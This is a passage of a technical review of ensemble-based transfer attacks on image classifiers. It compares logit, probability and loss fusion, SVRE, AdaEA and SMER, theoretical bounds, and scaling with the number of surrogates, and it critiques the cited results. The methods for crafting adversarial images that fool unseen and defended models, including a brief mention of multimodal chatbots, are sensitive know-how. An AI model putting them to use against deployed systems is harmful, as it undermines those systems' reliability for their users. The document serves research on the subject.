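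| Victim | FGSM, logits | FGSM, probabilities | FGSM, losses | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Logit fusion was best in every row. It was also best in all four tests of I-FGSM, the iterative attack without momentum, where it led probability fusion by 2.5 to 9.4 points and loss fusion by 3.4 to 10.8. With 1,000 images, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why logit fusion was best in all twelve comparisons, even though the tests shared images and models.

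Some of the results fit the gradients derived above. FGSM takes its only gradient at the clean image, where probability and loss fusion should be nearly the same, and their results are within 0.6 points of each other for every victim. Under MI-FGSM, which continues after some surrogates have been fooled, probability fusion leads loss fusion by 1.4 to 4.9 points. Logit fusion's lead is smallest, or tied for smallest, when ResNet-152 is the victim. In that case, all three surrogates belong to the Inception family, and related models may have more similar confidence in the same image, which would make the fusion rules differ less.

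Logit fusion also fooled the surrogates most often in ten of twelve tests, though Dong and colleagues describe it as consistently better. The two exceptions were the iterative attacks with ResNet-152 as the victim, where probability fusion had slightly higher success rates against the surrogate ensemble (99.9% versus 99.6% and 99.8% versus 99.6%). Loss fusion did worst against the surrogates in all twelve tests, as one would expect of a rule that gives little weight to confident models. Dong and colleagues attribute logit fusion's advantage to the fact that logits preserve the logarithmic relationships between probabilities and so carry finer detail about each model's output.

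Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the comparison with a more varied set of models. Their surrogates were ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet, and their victims were VGG-19, ResNeXt-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. They ran MI-FGSM for ten iterations with a budget of 16/255. Average success on the victims was 82.3% for logit fusion, 73.5% for probability fusion and 72.4% for loss fusion. When they gave each surrogate a differently transformed copy of the image, logit fusion still did best, with 86.5% against 75.0% for probability fusion and 73.1% for loss fusion.

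Zhang and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that logit fusion produces a much stronger gradient. That can't be the whole reason, because MI-FGSM removes the gradient's overall size before each step. In the worked example, logit fusion's two starting pulls also have the smallest sum. Their derivation uses the average of the surrogates' probabilities (0.741 for the example's true category) where the exact gradient of logit fusion has $q$, the softmax of the average logits (0.881). The way the pull is distributed among the surrogates is a more plausible explanation, though neither group measured it.

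A fourth strategy in the same test attacks the surrogates one after another, without fusion, and reached 85.2%, ahead of all three rules. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, calls this a longitudinal ensemble and notes that using one surrogate per iteration also greatly reduces computation. Zhang and colleagues credit its success to greedy optimisation, which makes faster progress when there are few iterations. Equal influence among the surrogates may also help. Standard MI-FGSM normalises each new gradient, so a surrogate with a tiny gradient adds as much to the running total as one with a large gradient.

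The 2024 test appears to be the most recent to compare all three rules. Wang and colleagues describe the rules in their 2026 benchmark, but their untargeted results include only one plain ensemble as a baseline. Many researchers now use logit fusion without testing the alternatives. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) uses it for its simplicity and effectiveness, citing Dong and colleagues. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the logits of two surrogates with equal weights. The evidence supports logit fusion for untargeted attacks of about ten steps. Both comparisons were untargeted, so they don't show which rule is best for forcing a chosen label. Probability fusion has the opposite bias in those targeted attacks, which often run for hundreds of steps.

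### What Liu and colleagues averaged

Later papers disagree about which rule Liu and colleagues used in the first large ensemble attack. Dong and colleagues credit them with averaging probabilities, as do *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) and Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, do the same and credit Dong and colleagues with averaging logits and losses. Yang and colleagues instead write that Liu and colleagues averaged losses and that Dong and colleagues introduced the logit and probability versions.

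Liu and colleagues' equation shows that they proposed probability fusion, but their procedure, which added up a separate Adam update for each surrogate, is harder to classify. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size, so a constant factor in front of a surrogate's gradient largely cancels out. Probability and loss fusion differ only in this factor, which is $\pi_k$ for probability fusion and $w_k$ for loss fusion. Because $\pi_k$ changes during the attack, it doesn't cancel completely, but the surrogates' updates would have been roughly similar in size under either rule. The images they tested therefore provide little evidence of how well probability fusion works when an attacker follows its gradient exactly.

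In a later paper, Yang and colleagues' equation for logit fusion puts the sum outside the loss, which would mean scaling down each surrogate's logits and then averaging the resulting losses. Their algorithm instead averages the logits and then computes one loss, so the attack they ran was ordinary logit fusion.

### Image encoders

Some surrogates have no categories to average over. An image encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content receive embeddings that point in similar directions. To make an encoder misread an image, an attacker can choose a target picture $t$ and raise the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. With several encoders $E_k$, the attacker maximises

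$$\sum_k w_k \cos\big(E_k(x^{*}),\, E_k(t)\big).$$

The attacker averages similarities rather than embeddings because embeddings from different encoders may have different numbers of entries, and the individual entries have no shared meaning. The gradient is $\sum_k w_k \nabla \cos_k$, where $\cos_k$ is encoder $k$'s similarity and $w_k$ is its weight. Apart from the weights, a given change in similarity counts equally for every encoder, much as a change in logits does in logit fusion. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and ignores the embedding's magnitude, so an encoder can't dominate just by producing large numbers. It can still have more influence than the others if its similarity changes faster as the pixels change.

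## When surrogates pull in different directions

A fusion rule sets how much each surrogate influences the image, but the surrogates' gradients may still point in different directions. Researchers call this gradient conflict when the gradients differ so much that their average is small or uninformative. Liu and colleagues measured an example in 2016, finding nearly orthogonal gradients, and later measurements agree. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.006 among three surrogates. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, found that gradients are closer between similar architectures and differ greatly between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

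Since 2021, several groups have designed attacks to handle this conflict, often reporting gains of ten points or more over plain averaging. A recent benchmark by another group found almost no gain.

### What averaging does to the gradients

Suppose $T$ surrogates have gradients $u_1, \dots, u_T$, each scaled to length 1, and let $\bar c$ be the average cosine over all pairs. The squared length of the average gradient is

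$$\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_i\sum_j u_i \cdot u_j = \frac{1+(T-1)\,\bar c}{T}.$$

Each gradient's dot product with itself contributes 1, and each pair of different gradients contributes its cosine. If the gradients are mutually orthogonal, $\bar c$ is zero and the average has length $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.5 for four surrogates and 0.18 for thirty.

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the 2016 study) looked for this shrinkage in practice. They ran the momentum attack MI-FGSM for ten steps with 1 to 30 surrogates and recorded the size of the averaged gradient. The size fell towards zero as they added surrogates, and they concluded that the optimisation stalls completely. They suspect that the gradients of ordinarily trained models point in more or less random directions.

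Thirty surrogate gradients pointing in random directions would still average to 18% of their individual length. For the average to reach zero, the gradients must either oppose one another or be small individually. Small gradients are plausible here because the team mainly studied targeted attacks, in which cross-entropy gradients fade once the surrogates assign high probability to the target label. The team also describes MI-FGSM as backpropagating through the sum of the surrogates' logits. Summing thirty models' logits instead of averaging them would multiply every margin by thirty, so the gradient would vanish soon after the target label had the largest logit.

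Whatever the cause, a short gradient should not slow MI-FGSM, whose steps don't depend on the gradient's overall size. The conflict matters because it changes the step's direction. Suppose the entries of the surrogates' gradients behave like independent draws from the same bell curve. The sign of the average then matches a given surrogate's own sign for 67% of the entries with four surrogates and 56% with thirty, where 50% would be chance. To a first approximation, with $T$ surrogates, the step raises each surrogate's loss by only $1/\sqrt{T}$ as much as a step along that surrogate's own signs would. Successive steps may also partly undo each other. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.002 between the ensemble's gradients at consecutive iterations.

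Some of this dilution is useful, though, to an attacker who wants to fool an unseen victim. Suppose every pair of models, including the victim, has a gradient cosine of 0.02. The cosine between the average surrogate gradient and the victim's is then 0.02 with one surrogate, 0.04 with four and 0.09 with thirty. The average gets shorter because the parts specific to each surrogate cancel out, so what the models share makes up more of it. This fits with what Liu and colleagues (2024) also found, that MI-FGSM's success on unseen models kept rising as they added surrogates, so the optimisation can't have stalled completely. Success rose more slowly than with SVRE, described next, or with the common weakness attack, which favours flat regions of the loss.

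### SVRE: correcting each surrogate against the average

The stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) adapts a technique for training models on large datasets. Xiong, Lin and colleagues, in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, place an inner loop inside each step of the ordinary attack:

1. Compute the ensemble's gradient $g^{\text{ens}}$ at the current image $x_t$, and make a working copy $\tilde x$ of the image.
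2. Pick a surrogate $k$ at random and compute the corrected gradient $\tilde g = \nabla J_k(\tilde x) - \big(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g^{\text{ens}}\big)$.
3. Add $\tilde g$ to a running total and move the working copy one sign step along that total. Repeat steps 2 and 3, sixteen times in all for four surrogates.
4. Discard the working copy and use the inner loop's total to take one real step from $x_t$.

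The bracket in step 2 is the difference between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the ensemble's at the starting image. In the first inner step, the copy is identical to $x_t$, so $\tilde g$ equals $g^{\text{ens}}$ whichever surrogate was picked. In later steps, $\tilde g$ is $g^{\text{ens}}$ plus the change in surrogate $k$'s gradient since the loop began.

Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE on four convolutional networks, three from the Inception family and a ResNet, using three as surrogates and the fourth as the victim. With a budget of 16/255 and ten outer steps, SVRE raised MI-FGSM's average success from 84.1% to 93.6%. With a stronger base attack that also rescaled, shifted and padded the image, SVRE raised average success only from 97.1% to 98.4%.

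The SVRE paper attributes the method's advantage over plain averaging to reduced variance between the models' gradients. The technique that SVRE adapts reduces the noise that comes from training on a few random examples at a time. A plain ensemble attack has no such noise, because it uses every surrogate at every step. SVRE introduces noise by choosing surrogates at random, then corrects for it. Its advantage may instead come from the inner loop, which gathers gradients along a path ahead of the current image.

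Because of its inner loop, SVRE computes 36 gradients per outer step with four surrogates, compared with 4 for plain averaging. Xiong and colleagues therefore let plain averaging run for more iterations, up to 360 gradient computations in total. Its success on unseen models gradually fell and stayed well below SVRE's. This rules out the explanation that SVRE does better only because it computes more gradients. However, an attacker with nine times the computing power has better uses for it than more iterations, such as adding surrogates.

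### AdaEA: weighting surrogates by how well they fool the others

Chen and colleagues' adaptive ensemble attack (AdaEA) recalculates the surrogates' weights at every step. It first takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient separately, which produces one trial image per surrogate, and runs every trial image through every surrogate. Let $s_{k,i}$ be surrogate $k$'s loss on the trial image made with surrogate $i$'s gradient. With $K$ surrogates, surrogate $i$'s score is

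$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}.$$

The score is high if surrogate $i$'s trial image raises the other surrogates' losses nearly as much as their own trial images do. A softmax over the scores gives the weights for averaging the logits. The constant $\beta$ is 10, which makes the weights sensitive to small differences. For example, two surrogates with loss ratios of 0.9 and 0.7 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

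AdaEA then filters out pixels on which the surrogates disagree. Each surrogate's gradient has three entries at a pixel, one per colour, and the attack averages the cosines between the surrogates' vectors. Where this average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the fused gradient to zero. With four surrogates, the average over all pairs can't fall below −1/3, so such a filter would remove only pixels where the four gradients almost cancel. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report a surprisingly large gain on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, where the filter alone raised average success from 27.3% to 42.4%.

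The AdaEA experiments used two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny) as surrogates, and the eight victims also included both types. The attacks used I-FGSM with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. AdaEA raised average success from 26.6% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 46.4% to 49.4% on ImageNet. Most of the ImageNet gain came from transformer victims. Success rose by about six points on ViT-Base but only 0.2 points on ResNet-50.

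### SMER: one surrogate at a time

SVRE and AdaEA both aim to bring the surrogates into closer agreement. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this discards useful information from individual surrogates, especially when the victim's architecture is very different. Its attack, SMER, has an inner loop as long as SVRE's, but each inner step follows a single surrogate's gradient without correction. SMER picks the surrogates in random order, using each one once before repeating any. It scales every gradient to the same size before adding it to a running total, which determines the real step.

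SMER also learns a weight for each surrogate. After each inner gradient, it computes the loss on the weighted average of the surrogates' logits, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to increase that loss. Tang and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning with the loss as the reward.

The learned weights probably matter less than the turn-taking. A surrogate's weight multiplies its logits, but rescaling the gradient removes any effect this has on the size of the surrogate's update. The weight can still change how strongly the gradient pushes the image towards one wrong label relative to another. The learning rule also gives more weight to surrogates that the image already fools, because this raises the fused loss, although the attack needs to focus more on the others. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of fusion rules also suggests that turn-taking matters more, because attacking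 surrogates in turn, without learned weights, beat all three rules. In Tang and colleagues' ablation, adding learned weights to the plain attack raises success, and then adding turn-taking raises it again. The ablation doesn't include turn-taking with fixed weights, so it can't show whether SMER needs the learning.

Tang and colleagues report that SMER raised the attack success rate on three adversarially trained victims from 44.0% to 62.1% in tests with four convolutional surrogates, a budget of 16/255 and momentum. With Chen and colleagues' mix of surrogates, it raised the rate from 81.8% to 90.8% on convolutional victims and from 78.5% to 88.4% on transformers.

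### The methods in other researchers' tests

The table shows each method's average success rate, in percent, on models outside the surrogate ensemble, with momentum as the base attack. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, and the others used ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255.

| Tested by | Surrogates | Victims | Plain averaging | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
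| Xiong and colleagues | 3 convolutional | 1 convolutional, in rotation | 84.1 | 93.6 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | 8 undefended | 37.1 | 23.0 | 54.8 | – |
| Tang and colleagues | 4 convolutional | 3 adversarially trained | 44.0 | 54.2 | 37.0 | 62.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | 6 transformers | 78.5 | 74.8 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 convolutional | 4 undefended, 4 defended | 72.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 80.4 |
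| Wang and colleagues | 4 convolutional | 4 transformers, 5 defences | 52.2 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 51.7 |

Each method does best in the paper that introduced it. SVRE beats plain averaging by nine points in its own paper but trails it by 14 in Chen and colleagues' test. AdaEA beats plain averaging by almost 18 points in that same test but trails it by seven in Tang and colleagues' first test. This last result may not be a fair comparison, because Tang and colleagues probably ran only AdaEA and SMER themselves and copied the other figures from Xiong and colleagues' paper. Their figures for plain averaging and SVRE on the adversarially trained victims match that paper's to the decimal.

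The last row comes from Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. The published average success rates are 66.8% for plain averaging, 67.1% for AdaEA, 66.2% for SVRE and 65.3% for SMER. These averages cover thirteen models, including the four surrogates, which nearly every image fools. The table excludes the surrogates, so its figures are lower. Excluding them also removes most of SMER's deficit, because SMER fooled the surrogates only 96% of the time.

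On the nine unseen models, the four methods are within about 1.2 points of one another. SMER is slightly ahead on transformers, with 55.3% against 54.4% for plain averaging, and AdaEA is slightly ahead on defended models, with 51.5% against 50.4%. The test used 1,000 images, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform equal-weight averaging, citing SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and the common weakness attack. Only AdaEA beats plain averaging in their table, by 0.3 points, and the common weakness attack scores 59.7%, about seven points below plain averaging.

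Some other rows of that table can't be compared with these. The caption lists the same four surrogates for every method, but Ghost Networks, which derives many variants from one model, fools ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and Inception v3 only 51.6%, as one would expect if ResNet-50 had been the only surrogate. MBA has the highest score, 74.1%, but it also derives its models from a single network and may have used only ResNet-50. Its lead is therefore not evidence that clever weighting of separate surrogates helps.

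The methods may still help in some cases, despite the benchmark's results. The benchmark used no transformers as surrogates, and AdaEA was designed for ensembles that mix transformers with convolutional networks. In Yang and colleagues' test, SVRE and SMER gained seven to eight points with four convolutional surrogates. Yang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had no reason to favour either. With a different base attack, which smooths the gradient to imitate averaging over shifted copies of the image, the gains shrank to 3.5 points for SVRE and 2.1 for SMER, and AdaEA fell slightly below plain averaging.

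*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) combines gradients from the image regions that convolutional networks and transformers focus on with gradients from the regions they ignore. It reports average gains of 15.0% over AdaEA and 9.6% over SMER, but if those methods barely beat plain averaging, the gains are little evidence of whether AdaEA's and SMER's weighting schemes help. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a shared direction by applying singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to the surrogates' gradients. A shared direction is hard to find this way when the gradients conflict severely. If they are orthogonal and equally long, all the singular values are equal and no direction stands out.

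### A comparison at equal cost

Yang and colleagues also timed each attack on 1,000 images. SVRE took 37 minutes, AdaEA 89 and SMER 93. Their own method draws four models at random from a pool of twenty at each step and averages the logits with equal weights. It took six minutes and reached 88.4%, eight points more than SMER. Averaging all twenty models at every step reached 93.2%. They estimate that this takes five times as much time and memory as using four, so it would still be faster than SVRE. An attacker who can download twenty models therefore seems better off using them than carefully weighting four.

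This doesn't settle whether weighting matters when the set of surrogates is fixed. A fair test would give every method the same surrogates, the same unrelated victim models and the same computing time, including the extra forward passes that AdaEA and SMER use to set their weights. Plain averaging could use its time for random image transformations or an inner loop of its own. If SVRE's advantage disappeared when plain averaging had an inner loop, SVRE's correction would be unnecessary. The test should also run SMER with fixed, equal weights and AdaEA with its weights shuffled among the surrogates. If neither change lowered success on unseen models, the weights would not explain why these attacks work. The test would need several sets of surrogates, some with transformers and some without, because existing results differ most between those two cases.

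## Why fooling many models carries over to others

Averaging over surrogates ensures at most that an image fools those surrogates. Dong and colleagues suggested why it might also fool other models by comparing attacking to training. A classifier trained on many photographs can label new ones. In an attack, the surrogates serve as the training data, so an image optimised against many of them may likewise fool new classifiers.

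### The surrogates as a sample

Spelled out, the comparison is an argument with four premises:

1. The surrogates are a random sample from a population of models.
2. The attack finds an image with a high average loss on that sample.
3. With enough surrogates, an image's average loss on the sample is close to its average loss over the population.
4. The victim belongs to the population.

If all four hold, the image has a high average loss over the population, and the victim will probably misclassify it. A high average does not guarantee this, because a few models can dominate it. If one model in ten has a loss of 20 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the average is 2.09. The average would be about the same if every model gave the true label a probability of only 12%, but here nine models in ten still classify the image correctly.

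An attacker can easily find an image with a high loss on the surrogates, since they can inspect those models and check the result. It is harder to ensure that the image's average loss on the surrogates is close to its average over the whole population of models. The law of large numbers would be enough if the image were chosen in advance. But the attack picks the image that does best against these particular surrogates, so its score partly reflects luck. The argument therefore needs the two averages to be close for every image the attack might have picked.

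### A bound on the transferability error

Yao and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss of image $x$ over the population and $L_E(x)$ its average loss on $T$ surrogates. The attack picks $x^{*}$, the image within the perturbation budget with the highest $L_E$. The ideal choice would have been $x^{\text{best}}$, the image with the highest $L_P$. The transferability error is the difference between them, $L_P(x^{\text{best}}) - L_P(x^{*})$, and it satisfies

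$$L_P(x^{\text{best}}) - L_P(x^{*}) \le \big[L_P(x^{\text{best}}) - L_E(x^{\text{best}})\big] + \big[L_E(x^{*}) - L_P(x^{*})\big].$$

The right-hand side equals the left-hand side plus $L_E(x^{*}) - L_E(x^{\text{best}})$, which can't be negative because $x^{*}$ has the highest loss on the surrogates. Each bracket is the gap between sample and population loss for one image, so the transferability error is at most twice the largest such gap. If the attack doesn't reach the maximum surrogate loss, the shortfall adds to the bound.

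The size of the gap depends on how easily an attacker can tailor an image to particular surrogates. Yao and colleagues measure this with a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of learning theory. Mark each surrogate at random with a plus or a minus, then look for an image that has a high loss on the plus models and a low loss on the minus models. If such images exist for most patterns of signs, the attack can easily exploit the surrogates' quirks. For fully connected networks with $l$ layers, the complexity is at most

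$$\frac{(\sqrt{2l\ln 2}+1)\,B\,W}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $B$ is the largest size of an input and $W$ multiplies together the largest weight norm in each layer. Four times as many surrogates halve this limit, and smaller weights lower it too.

The full bound is four times the complexity plus a term for an unlucky draw of surrogates. With $T$ independent surrogates and 95% confidence, the second term is about $13\beta/\sqrt{T}$, where $\beta$ is the largest possible loss. The transferability error can never exceed $\beta$, so the bound is uninformative below about 170 surrogates. The complexity term requires far more. In a 16-layer network with a weight norm of only 2 in each layer, $W$ is 65,536, and pushing the term below 1 would take more than a trillion surrogates. The theorem gives a reason to expect more surrogates to help, but it can't be used to estimate how much 4 or 64 surrogates achieve.

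Yao and colleagues also tested the advice to use less complex surrogates. They fine-tuned three ImageNet models so that their weights became slightly smaller, and MI-FGSM's success rate on five unseen models rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The fine-tuning used a different loss function, so the smaller weights may not be the cause.

### Are downloaded models a random sample?

Attackers download popular models, which share training data, training recipes and designs. Yao and colleagues accept that assuming independent surrogates is unrealistic, so their bound includes a term that grows with the dependence between the surrogates' weights. If all $T$ surrogates are copies of one model, this term grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound stops shrinking, as it should. Their worked example is too optimistic. It describes a core group of models from which the others are drawn, but the calculation places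 no restriction on the others' weights. Its conclusion that the bound still shrinks when the core grows more slowly than the ensemble therefore doesn't cover surrogates that are near-copies of one another.

Correlated surrogates provide less information than the same number of independent ones, just as interviewing several people in each household tells a survey less than interviewing the same number of people from separate households. If the surrogates' departures from the population average have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, 64 surrogates provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten.

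Surrogates drawn independently will still agree on an image if nearly every model in the population misclassifies it, and a small sample is then at its most reliable. Yao and colleagues point out that models tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong, and infer that the models are dependent, but this agreement doesn't show dependence.

The attacker also needs a single population that contains the victim and that the surrogates fairly represent. The main theorem assumes that surrogates and victim differ only in their weights. An extension defines the population as all models with low error on the task, which includes any competent victim. But the wider the population, the less plausible it is that a few public ImageNet classifiers are a random sample of it.

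Adversarial examples may transfer less well between models trained by different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labelled images, with three methods that learn from unlabelled ones. They put a simple classifier on top of each network and attacked them all with the same loss. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception v3 that had all had supervised training. They transferred poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. An attacker who collects surrogates with varied architectures may therefore still have only one kind of model if they were all trained the same way. These tests used single surrogates and small images, so they don't show how well an ensemble that mixes training methods would work.

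### Does the theory favour diverse surrogates?

Yao and colleagues draw a second piece of advice from their theory, which is to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. Take a task with two labels, +1 and −1, let $f(x)$ be a model's score for image $x$, and use the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$ as the loss. With $\bar f(x)$ for the average score over the population,

$$L_P(x) = \underbrace{(\bar f(x)-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

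This is the usual split of mean squared error into squared bias and variance. A higher $L_P(x^{*})$ means a lower transferability error, so increasing either term seems to help the attacker.

This is misleading, as an invented example shows. The image's true label is +1, and a model classifies the image correctly if it gives it a positive score.

| Image | Scores across the population | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Models fooled |
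|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all −0.2 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 | 100% |
| B | half −1, half +0.6 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 2.08 | 50% |

By this measure, image B transfers better even though it fools half as many models. Squaring the errors gives extra weight to the large errors that B causes in some models.

Even with a better loss, the advice wouldn't follow from the identity. The variance is across the whole population's scores on one image. Swapping surrogates doesn't change that population, so it can affect the variance only by changing the image the attack produces. Yao and colleagues prove a matching identity for the surrogates' average loss. That identity does include the variance among the surrogates, but the loss measures success on models the attacker already has. Varied surrogates may still help by representing the population better, but that is a claim about sampling and needs separate evidence.

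The variance hardly mattered in Yao and colleagues' experiments. They trained 54 small networks by combining six designs, three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. The designs were fully connected or convolutional networks with one to three such layers. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset as the surrogates (MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures). Attacks succeeded more often as they added surrogates, up to 18 in one attack. When they tracked attacks step by step, the variance was about a tenth of the loss. When they varied the number of surrogates on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term and sometimes fell while success rose.

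These experiments fit the sampling argument unusually well, because the surrogates and the victim were trained on the same data. But they don't isolate the effect of the number of surrogates. Yao and colleagues added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards. Since the victim was also convolutional, some of the gain may have come from the later surrogates being more similar to it.

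### From one surrogate to 64

In their study of scaling laws, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how the number of surrogates affects an attack on full-sized models. They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and drew random subsets of 1 to 64 models. With each subset they ran targeted attacks on 100 images from the 2017 contest, using five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird) and a budget of 8/255. The attack ran for 40 steps and combined the common weakness attack with random changes to each image's frequency spectrum. The seven victims included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models, none of which were among the surrogates.

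They found that the attack success rate (ASR) follows

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is again the number of surrogates. The slope $\alpha$ was the same for victims with the same architecture, while $C$ also varied with the target label and the attack's settings. The typical error of the fit was five to six percentage points, and results for small $T$ depended heavily on which surrogates the draw had picked.

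With logarithmic growth, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same amount. At five points per doubling, going from one surrogate to 64 adds 30 points, about the gain that Liu and colleagues report on ordinary classifiers. The sixty-fifth surrogate adds only about 0.1 points. They describe the victims' loss as falling exponentially, but they also fit it with straight lines against $\log T$, so each added surrogate lowers the loss by less than the one before.

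The law can't continue indefinitely, because a logarithm grows without limit and a success rate can't exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues reached this limit with untargeted attacks and had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see a straight line. Over only six doublings, a logarithm is also hard to distinguish from the middle of an S-shaped curve that later levels off.

Their theory doesn't predict a logarithm either. For surrogates drawn independently, it predicts that the gap between the attack's loss and the best achievable loss shrinks like $1/T$, so doubling the number of surrogates $T$ should halve the gap. With cross-entropy, the predicted gap is $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of brightness values in the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 64 surrogates, this comes to 1,176. A classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 categories has a loss of 6.9, so the formula isn't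 useful for ensembles of this size. The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image, which is usually wrong for an image at the limit of its perturbation budget.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models break the independence assumption, since the surrogates and victims are all public models trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem only as a sign that the attack converges. The 64 surrogates include eight RegNets, seven VGGs and five ResNets, and 62 of the 64 had the standard ImageNet training.

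This overlap suggests another reason for the rising success. A larger random subset is more likely to include a model closely related to the victim, and ResNeXt, for example, is derived directly from ResNet. The gain could then come mostly from the best-matched surrogate in the subset and little from averaging. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by removing every surrogate related to the victim and then increasing $T$. Liu and colleagues didn't run one, although they did choose victims with different architectures from the surrogates.

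The optimiser matters as well. The straight line appeared only with methods meant to reduce gradient conflict, while MI-FGSM's gains were slower and didn't follow it. The sampling argument is about the image that maximises the attacker's objective, however the attacker finds it, so the law partly reflects how well each method searches for that image.

Adding surrogates also helped against defended models, even though the surrogates had no special defences. Liu and colleagues report that success rose by more than 20% on adversarially trained models and by more than 30% on DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it. The gain was more than 70% on HGD, the denoiser TSAIL used to win the 2017 defence track. These appear to be percentage points. In their introduction, however, they give the gain on defended models as only "over 10%". Success also rose with more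 surrogates on multimodal chatbots, but with much more variation between models.

### Features that different models share

Transferability error measures how close an attack comes to the best possible image, but not how well that image fools models. If models had unrelated weaknesses, no small perturbation would fool most of them, and adding surrogates wouldn't help.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and robust if this remains true when an adversary changes each image, within the budget, to make $y f(x)$ as low as possible. Training encourages a model to use every useful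 feature, including those that are fragile (not robust) or that people can't see. An attacker can then reverse the fragile features with a small perturbation, which also misleads any other model that relies on them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each training image was altered slightly so that a standard classifier would read it as another class, and was then given that wrong label. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new classifier was trained on these images and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. With wrong labels chosen at random, its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still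 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The perturbations must have carried information about the target classes that also holds for unaltered photographs.

They linked this to transfer by training five architectures on a harder set of this kind, built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but an experiment meant as a rebuttal added a sixth that supports it.

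Some adversarial examples are quirks of a single model and carry no such information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples of this kind by pushing an image towards a wrong label on one ResNet-18 while pushing ten other ResNet-18s towards the true label. The images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained ResNet-18 gave the target label to only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. A classifier trained on the new images with their wrong labels was 2.5% accurate on normal test images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

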